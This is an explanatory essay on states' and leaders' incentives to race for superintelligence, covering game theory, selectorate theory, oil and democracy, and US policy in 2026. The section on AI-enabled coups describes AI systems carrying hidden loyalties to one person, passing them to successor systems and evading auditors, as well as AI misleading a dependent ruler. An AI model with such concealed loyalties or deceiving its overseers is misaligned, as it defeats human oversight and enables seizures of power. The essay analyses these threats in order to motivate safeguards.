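# Leaders' incentives to capture the gains of superintelligence, and the case for mutual restraint

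## What superintelligence could give its controllers, and who competes for it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, engineering, military planning and persuasion. Whoever controlled such a system might hold more power than any government has had. Researchers in philosophy, international relations and AI policy therefore ask whether rival states will race to build it, who inside the winning state would end up in charge, and whether an agreement to hold back could work.

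### The basic terms

Superintelligence (often written ASI, for artificial superintelligence) has no universally accepted definition. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing, defines it as a system that vastly exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts only the tasks that matter economically, and calls its definition merely the least controversial one.

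Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political problems fast AI progress would raise, puts AGI at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

AGI could lead to superintelligence through a feedback loop, in which AI that can do the work of AI researchers helps build better AI, which then does that work better still. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's cognitive labour rivals that of humans, the paper argues, a century of technical progress could fit into a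 decade. The gains could include much longer healthy lives and enough material wealth to give everyone what billionaires have today. The same decade could also bring new bioweapons and swarms of armed drones.

Official American usage has recently made the word ambiguous. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the text of an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gives the new term the old term's statutory definition. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump's speech at a summit in Shenzhen that November, in which he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence. Under the order's definition, he was talking about AI in general.

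A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to confer one. The jump in military power has to be very fast, because rivals who see a slow rise coming can keep pace with projects of their own, or can interfere before the leader finishes. The jump also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state is fairly safe today because it can strike back even in a war that it is losing, so the holder of superintelligence would need some way to stop the retaliation. AGI might not bring such an advantage to its first developer at all, since a country could profit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it got there first. (Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage in order to see what follows from it. They do not argue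 that it would exist.)

Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its developers can't direct or stop. The state that built the system would suffer along with everyone else, so Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public harm. They cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale.

Capture is a different danger from losing control of a superintelligence. In capture, the system follows instructions, and a leader or small group keeps control of it and most of its gains. Learning to control the system does not prevent capture and may make the danger worse, because a system that reliably obeys is far more useful to a would-be dictator than one nobody can steer.

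### Two contests

The term "AI race" usually refers to the contest between states for the lead. Inside each state, people and institutions also compete to control the system. They include the company that trained it, the head of the project, the security services, the president, and bodies that answer to voters.

Winning a race against a foreign rival can also decide who holds power at home, as an invented case shows. Two countries, Arvia and Belmar, are both trying to build superintelligence. To keep out Belmar's spies, Arvia's president moves the work to a closed site, where forty people report to a director who reports to the president. Arvia succeeds first. Within weeks its system can disable Belmar's missiles and read its government's messages, and Belmar gives in. But the system can also be used this way against Arvia's own army, courts and newspapers, and it can replace the officers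 and officials who might have refused an unlawful order. Arvia's parliament funded the project to beat Belmar, but it never voted on who may give the system instructions, and it now has no means of taking that power away from the people who hold it.

Katzke and Futerman make the same argument about the United States. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. They think a race adds to the danger because a project that has to be quick and secret leaves little room for public oversight.

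Legislatures and courts would also have trouble keeping up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence among the main risks, points out that technology could speed up a great deal while human thought and institutional schedules would not. It imagines the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

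The argument that victory abroad would lead to control at home has gaps. If Arvia had several competing projects, no single director would hold the only system. If the system put the constitution above its operators' orders, as Katzke and Futerman think it would need to, the president would gain much less from owning it. And if Arvia's lead built up slowly, as thousands of firms adopted AI, the country might become stronger without giving any one person control. All of this is reasoning from assumed capabilities, since there is no real case to study.

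### Who is competing in late 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and the main ones are American or Chinese. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, the three big US developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and China's Alibaba all released new flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). None of these is superintelligence in the sense used here, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other areas too, partly because of Beijing's policy focus. Washington is becoming more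 involved. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has told AI laboratories to report incidents. On 16 November the Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Yet the government still relies on the companies to assess and control their own systems, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The companies' main commitment is a voluntary accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and convene an oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá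 umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

### Payoffs, best responses and stable outcomes

Whether the contest between states becomes an all-out race depends partly on what each expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, can model this as two states that each choose either to restrain themselves or to race. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. A state's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other state does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

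Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left would end up alone. The theory identifies these stable outcomes but does not predict which one the friends will settle on.

In the tables below, State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

*A prisoner's dilemma*

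| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

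*A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt*

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff for racing while the other side holds back has changed. It has dropped from 4 to 2, perhaps because a lone winner runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds. A now does better to hold back if the other side does, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2, but should still race if the other side races, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0.

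With these payoffs, two outcomes are stable, one where both states hold back and one where both race. A state that starts racing while the other holds back lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2, and a state that stops while the other races lowers its own from 1 to 0. The outcomes where only one state races are unstable, because either state would do better by matching the other.

Which equilibrium the states reach depends on their beliefs. Let $p$ be the probability A assigns to B holding back. On average, restraint is then worth $3p$ to A, and racing is worth $2p + (1 - p) = p + 1$. Restraint is worth more when $3p > p + 1$, or $p > 1/2$, which means A thinks B is more likely than not to hold back.

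Katzke and Futerman, who think the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, give a table with the same numbers except that mutual restraint is worth 10. (The table represents a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff is read first. If the row player's payoff is read first, as is usual, restraint is the best choice whatever the other side does.) The condition then becomes $10p > p + 1$, so restraint is A's better choice if A thinks the chance that B will hold back is more than one in nine. If the other payoffs stay the same, states that gain more from mutual restraint need less trust to choose it.

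These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Most of the argument concerns the payoff for racing alone, which depends on how much a winner could do with its lead, how likely it is to lose control of the system, and whether a rival would attack before the project was finished. Published models of the race produce either kind of game, depending on their inputs.

The tables also leave out the contest inside each state, because they give the state a single payoff even though particular people make the decision. Suppose winning alone is worth 2 to Arvia as a country but 4 to its president, who would then have no rivals at home, and all the other payoffs are the same for both. Arvia's citizens then face a trust dilemma, while their president faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if Belmar is certain to hold back.

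### Five positions and four disputed questions

Five positions run through the debate, and they differ largely in how they fill in these payoffs or propose to change them:

- A leader who seeks power has reason to want sole control of superintelligence, because it could replace the supporters that the leader now has to keep satisfied.
- One's own country should reach superintelligence first, because coming second would leave it at the mercy of a rival.
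- Rival states should agree to hold back, each on condition that the others do, and should check on one another.
- States should deter rivals by threatening to sabotage or attack any project that gets close, so that racing alone stops paying.
- States should build superintelligence together and share its gains, even though the joint project would itself become very powerful.

People who hold these positions disagree on four questions. Would the first to build superintelligence gain lasting control, or would others catch up? Does expecting rivals to race force a state to race, as in the first table, or only make racing tempting while trust is low? Do leaders gain from a race that leaves their countries worse off? And can rival states verify an agreement, and keep it once one of them sees a chance to win by breaking it?

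## Why a leader who seeks power would want sole control

In the invented case of Arvia, the president came out of the race able to govern without the army, the courts or parliament. Leaders normally need other people's cooperation and have to give them something in return. A theory from political science describes what they give, and it helps show what a leader would gain from a superintelligence that obeyed nobody else.

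### What a leader pays for support

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want to stay in office, whatever else they want. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly half the voters. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

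A leader raises revenue, spends some of it on keeping his coalition, and can use the rest as he likes. If revenue is $R$ and the coalition has $W$ members who each cost $c$, he keeps $R - cW$. If revenue is 100 and each member costs 0.05, he keeps 50 with a coalition of 1,000 and 99.5 with a coalition of 10.

The size of the coalition also matters to everyone outside it. Suppose a clean water system costs 10 and is worth 0.02 to each person in the country. A leader with 1,000 supporters should build it, because he can then pay them 20 less in total and keep 60 instead of 50. A leader with 10 supporters would save only 0.2, so he pays them in cash instead. The system is worth building for the leader once his coalition has more than 500 members. According to the theory, this is why democracies provide more public goods than dictatorships, even if democratic leaders are no kinder.

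The price of a supporter isn't really fixed, since a challenger can make a better offer. But the challenger may drop his new friends once he is in power. If he then picks his coalition at random from a selectorate of $S$ people, a defector has a $W/S$ chance of a place in it. With a selectorate of 100,000, that is 1 in 100 for a coalition of 1,000, and 1 in 10,000 for a coalition of 10. Supporters in a small coalition have a lot to lose by defecting, which keeps them loyal. (In the full theory they usually get more each than members of a large coalition do, although the leader spends less in total. The fixed price of 0.05 leaves this out.)

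Scholars dispute how well the theory fits the facts. The book compares many countries using an index of coalition size, built partly from ratings that other researchers use to measure democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, 2008) argues that the book didn't properly separate coalition size from democracy, and that many of its results fail once this is corrected. Morrow and his coauthors ran new tests and replied that coalition size still had effects of its own. The argument about AI doesn't require the full theory, only that leaders depend on some people and find that dependence burdensome.

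### What changes when machines do the work

Every version of the calculation above includes some supporters, because the leader needs people to carry guns, run the ministries and produce the revenue. If machines did all of this, $W$ could fall to zero. The leader would then keep all 100, less the cost of running the machines.

A dictator who already rules with 10 supporters would gain only 0.5 in extra money by getting rid of them, so money is a weak reason to do it. Safety is a better reason, since any of the 10 could join a plot, unlike a machine that reliably follows its owner's orders. An elected leader would gain more money by this calculation because he starts with a much larger coalition, but more people could also try to stop him.

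Superintelligence would probably change the revenue too. Suppose it rises from 100 to 10,000. If 1,000 supporters still settle for 0.05 each, they cost the leader only 50, and he could afford to be generous to the whole country. If they hold out for half of the revenue, as they got before, they cost 5,000. But they can hold out only if the leader still needs them, and great wealth takes away that need.

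The coalition would probably disappear gradually. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the people who supply them could refuse to until machines took over that work too. In the meantime, a leader might need the support of engineers instead of generals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. The paper takes some of its history from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this need had done a lot to make states more responsive. Economic competition gives a state reason to pay for schools, and needing a motivated army gives it reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services.

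AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, they also generate most of its tax revenue, and the government loses much less when its citizens are ill, badly educated or on strike. Human soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders and come from the population it might want to mistreat. Neither would be true of automated forces. Better surveillance could also let a government break up a protest before it grew. Officials and judges would also lose their discretion in applying the law if AI systems drafted and interpreted it.

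Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would automate to keep up with rival states, to save money, and because AI systems don't take bribes or build their own followings. Kulveit and colleagues also don't think that handing out the proceeds would solve the problem. If citizens live on payments from the state instead of paying taxes to it, they lose their leverage over the state and it gains leverage over them.

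Their argument should also worry a would-be sole ruler, because sole control is only worth having if the AI systems do what their owner wants. They describe politicians who still formally decide, but who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A ruler who had dismissed everyone else would rely on his systems in the same way, with no human left to tell him if they were misleading him.

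### The evidence from oil

No state has yet managed without its citizens' labour, so the closest evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing their own people. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that can ignore their citizens more easily. Political scientists have argued for 25 years about whether oil has this effect.

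In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports had lower democracy scores than their income, religion and political history would predict, and not only in the Middle East. He also found some support for three explanations. The first is that governments with oil revenue tax lightly and spend freely, which reduces public demand for a say in government. The second is that they can afford larger security forces. The third is that oil wealth doesn't move people into the industrial and service jobs that elsewhere seem to make them push for democracy.

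Comparisons between countries can mislead because oil states differ from other states in many ways. A badly run country, for example, may fail to develop any other industry, and so end up both dependent on oil and undemocratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, using data that in some cases went back to 1800, to test whether a country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests more reliance on resources went with more democracy.

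Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that averaging over two centuries hides a break in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and collected the profit themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth hindered democracy only after this change.

Kevin Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, tried to isolate oil's effect on democracy by studying oil discoveries, whose timing and size depend partly on luck. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels of oil, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy 30 years later.

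This evidence suggests that oil money helps autocrats stay in power when it reaches the government. There is weaker evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one.

An oil-rich king can do without taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers, policemen and clerks. AI could be worse than oil in this respect, because it could replace them too. However, the profits from AI go first to private companies, somewhat as oil profits did before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a lot whether the government takes over those companies or taxes them so heavily that it no longer needs revenue from anyone else.

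### How one person could end up in control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper considers AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI companies would be best placed to misuse it. The paper describes three things that would make a coup more likely.

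A leader could have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them alone, meaning that its systems put the leader's instructions ahead of the law and of everyone else's instructions. This could happen without anyone announcing a plan for a dictatorship. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably argue that military systems should obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's examples, a country rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. Their developers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority when they conflict.

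Another is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the likeliest person to arrange this. It would be hard now because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. It would get easier if AI systems did most of the development work and few people were watching. A system with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the systems it helped build, including ones the government or the army later bought. Tests for hidden loyalties may improve too, and Forethought doesn't claim to know whether detection will outpace concealment, but it points out that auditors will struggle if their own AI is much weaker than the company's.

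The last is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable systems than anyone else. This could happen if fewer organisations can afford to compete, if one pulls far ahead once AI speeds up its research, or if a government merges them into a single project. It could also happen inside one company. Companies will rightly restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand an exemption. And once AI systems can do the research, fewer human researchers will need access.

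Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange, because its holder gets better political advice than his opponents and better tools than the people checking his systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the American government puts a single director in charge of a national project, and the director, rather than the president, ends up controlling the army. So a president who wants a secret, centralised project to increase his own power risks losing power to whoever runs it.

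Forethought's proposed safeguards are rules about what AI may do, technical measures that enforce those rules, and arrangements that keep several independent people and bodies powerful enough to object.

| Danger | Main safeguards in Forethought's proposal | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | AI systems follow the law. No one person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. | The law is unclear, or a popular leader changes the rules in a crisis. |
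| Hidden loyalty | Independent auditors examine the model, its training data and its code. Separate teams handle different stages of development. | The auditors have too little access, or weaker AI than the developer. |
| Exclusive access | Developers tell legislators and auditors what their systems can do, and share useful capabilities widely. | Some capabilities are too dangerous to share, so a few people keep them. |

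Forethought also advises governments against merging developers into one project unless they have to. It accepts that a single project could reduce racing and improve security, but outsiders would find that project much harder to check, and no rival would have systems good enough to detect misconduct.

### Would a leader try, and would it work?

Most leaders aren't trying to become dictators. Many would rather be safe, or be remembered well, than hold total power, and a coup is a risky way to get either. But a wish for safety can lead to the same place. A leader who fears a coup, or prosecution after leaving office, is better off with guards who can't change sides. A leader who wants to be remembered for ending poverty may come to see parliament as an obstacle. Forethought makes the further point that leaders have everyday reasons to want AI that does as they say, long before they think of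 seizing power. Once the systems are in place, the same leader can change his mind, or a worse one can inherit them. (Like Arvia's president, a leader who values sole control may also race when his country would do better to hold back.)

Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if they found themselves with an easy chance. If most leaders are opportunists of this kind rather than plotters, even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts. Leaders also have a selfish reason to support safeguards early on, while none of them knows who will end up in control. That reason weakens as the likely winner becomes clear, so the best time to agree on the rules is before anyone is close to control.

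Another objection is that soldiers and officials tend to join the side they expect to win, so a plotter has to persuade many people that he has already more or less succeeded. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A president who ordered robots to surround parliament would still face a human army, a civil service and a public who expected him to fail.

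This objection is a good one while humans do most of the work. It weakens with automation, because a machine that obeys one person follows orders regardless of what other machines do. Even partial automation could be enough to weaken it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces were unable to step in. The expectations that matter most are therefore those of the people who could still intervene. Openness about what the leader's systems can and can't do makes officers harder to bluff.

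Developers could also build AI that refuses unlawful orders. In principle this might be a better check than human conscience, which threats and money can overcome. A country whose soldiers were all machines that refused to fire on its parliament would be safer from coups than any country is now. But it is unclear what the machines would do in a constitutional crisis, when the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what the law is. Many of the steps that help a coup succeed are also legal, or become legal when a compliant legislature changes the law. And military commanders may not want weapons that can refuse their orders. At the time of Forethought's report, military AI followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping to the law.

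Forethought suggests some simpler rules that need less judgment. For example, a country could bar autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens. It could require that orders to large groups of them come from several people, and let a court veto unlawful orders. It could also give the weapons an off switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. Even these rules have edge cases, and they all depend on someone checking that the deployed systems are the ones that passed the tests.

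Finally, a country could buy its AI from several suppliers, so that each supplier's systems can monitor the others'. In April 2025 Forethought expected the number of leading projects to shrink, but there are still several suppliers to choose from. Buying from several protects against a company boss with a hidden agenda, provided the suppliers don't all rely on the same underlying system. It protects much less against a president, because if every supplier sells the government systems that obey him, none of those systems will check him. To prevent this, at least some of the suppliers, or the law, would have to impose terms that he can't change alone.

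### Checks in the United States

An American president has to deal with elections, courts, a Congress that controls spending, and officers who swear an oath to the Constitution. These checks work through people who can say no. They will carry over to AI only if someone builds them into the systems, or into rules about who may use them. Washington's measures so far mostly address the risk of losing control of AI instead.

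The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists its four layers:

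- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from getting into computer systems they shouldn't;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

Every step in the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are left to work out standards among themselves. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they have since set a date of 31 December 2026 for announcing how they plan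 to put the internal controls in place, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for those controls.

Some of this would help against capture by a company boss. Forethought also recommends outside auditors and strong independent boards. An auditor with enough access might find a hidden loyalty, but the accord doesn't specifically ask auditors to look for one. And a founder who holds most of the voting shares can usually replace the board.

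The accord's four layers don't address who may give the technology orders, so they don't guard against capture by a president. Its aim, as quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is technology that "behaves as intended". Technology that helped a president capture the gains of superintelligence would meet that aim, because the danger lies in what the president intends.

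The bodies that would enforce anything further mostly answer to the president as well. Trump said that the country already had regulation through "the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Both are part of the executive branch. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), also belong to the executive branch. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and it will report to Trump and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Its report is supposed to cover civil liberties and consider whether the law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Lori Trahan,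 a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the task force has no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 also asks companies to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Three months later, the framework for these reviews was still not public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. Early access makes it harder for a company to hide what it has. But Forethought wants legislators from all the major parties to get this information too, because otherwise the executive branch would be keeping the secret instead of the company.

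Congress has done less. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence act, provides for a Defense Department committee on advanced AI, which must report by 31 January 2027. The committee's work includes ways for people to override AI systems, which helps with loss of control but doesn't protect anyone from the person who controls the override. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover much of the same ground as the accord, including risk management inside companies and outside evaluation. Several states already require companies to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. These laws have more force than a promise, but they are also aimed at companies.

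The American measures leave open who may instruct the most capable systems, how many people have to agree, and whether a president can demand a version without the usual restrictions. Forethought wrote its safeguards for democracies, and several rely on opposition parties, or on legislatures and courts that can overrule the head of government. In China, the Communist Party controls all of these, so a leader's main check is the rest of the party leadership, and loyal machines would let him rule without them.

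## The case for reaching superintelligence first

If loyal machines could let a leader in Beijing rule permanently, and perhaps rule other countries too, other countries have a reason to build superintelligence before he does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He wrote about the United States and its allies, but any state that trusted itself more than its rival could reason the same way.

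### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument assumes that someone will build superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes racing, says that people who want their own side to build it first typically believe it is inevitable, and so better in their hands than in anyone else's. It would not be inevitable if every state able to build it held back, so the argument also needs a reason to think that they won't.

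In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in his essay, Aschenbrenner argues that whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's technological lead over Iraq.

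Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't show that a technological lead can defeat a nuclear state. For that, Aschenbrenner relies on weapons that don't exist yet, such as sensors that can find the quietest submarines and tiny drones that can sabotage missile launchers. If AI progress became fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might do, because the first superintelligent systems could disable an enemy's forces by hacking. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science, or how much practical friction would slow this down. (Whether such a lead would last is a separate dispute.)

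Some winners would also be much worse than others. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and he points to the Chinese Communist Party's mass detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as reasons not to trust it with that power. He says his case rests only partly on Americans having better values. He also isn't sure what the right values are, so he wants a world where people can still find and correct their mistakes.

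This premise changes the payoffs a lot. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state that held back while its rival raced got 0, and restraint was its better choice if it thought its rival more likely than not to hold back. Suppose that living under the rival's superintelligence is worth −10 instead. If $p$ is again the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is now worth $3p - 10(1 - p) = 13p - 10$, and racing is still worth $p + 1$. Restraint is better only if $p > 11/12$, so a state would have to be about 92% sure that its rival would hold back. The risk of losing control lowers this threshold. If that risk takes 5 off every outcome in which anyone races, the threshold drops to 11/17, or about 65%.

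Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, a secret crash programme could have given one of them an overwhelming advantage. A ban on superintelligence would be like an agreement to go to zero. The comparison is good if a government could get months ahead before anyone noticed it was cheating, but much weaker if the work is hard to hide.

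Finally, a lead gives a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to stop for about six months during the most dangerous period to check that they can control what they are building. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind. He therefore considers a close race the most dangerous situation, even for the winner.

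Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a deal. China would accept limits on its own AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and leave China's internal affairs alone. He models the deal on how the United States offered to help other countries with civilian nuclear power if they didn't spread nuclear weapons. But by his own account the winner could overpower everyone, so China would have only the winner's word that the deal would last.

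Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the winner remaining a democracy. He writes that anyone would find it hard to resist using superintelligence to crush opposition, and he hopes the American constitutional system will cope. But the checks on an American president described earlier don't yet cover machines that obey him.

Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than his political ones. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a security emergency, but it loosened its controls on chip exports for a time.

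### A coalition of democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. But Amodei saw no reason to expect that AI would favour democracy by itself, so he suggested that a coalition of democracies should take the lead in AI and keep it, at least for a while. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

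Amodei would start sharing early, while Aschenbrenner would make his main offer to China once victory was certain. A coalition might also be safer than a single winner because its members could restrain one another, though whether they could depends on who controls the systems. The leading Western developers are American, so an American government that broke with its allies could probably keep most of the power.

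Amodei called this strategy an "entente". Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that it is against America's own security interests, mainly because nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build.

Amodei has since put more weight on the dangers at home. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 and covered at the time by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he doubted that existing political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring. He argued that democracies should use AI to defend themselves, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down, but only as much as America's lead over China allowed.

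That condition leaves open how big a lead must be before the leader will slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, put this question to people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States would have room to slow down. None of them had a clear answer. Chinese models had consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up. If leaders always want a bigger lead, they will never make time for safety work.

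### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the top priority rating under the system that decides which defence orders suppliers must fill first.

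The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. The recommendation didn't claim that China had a similar programme. Some of the commissioners' ideas were fairly ordinary. According to ThePrint, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, suggested faster permits for data centres as an example of how government and industry could work together.

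Two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still promoting the proposal in February 2025, in Axios's *US-China commission pushes race to AGI*. The commission has since changed its priorities. Its most ambitious proposal that November was a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission put one priority on advanced technologies, including AI, in a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether it revived the AGI programme.

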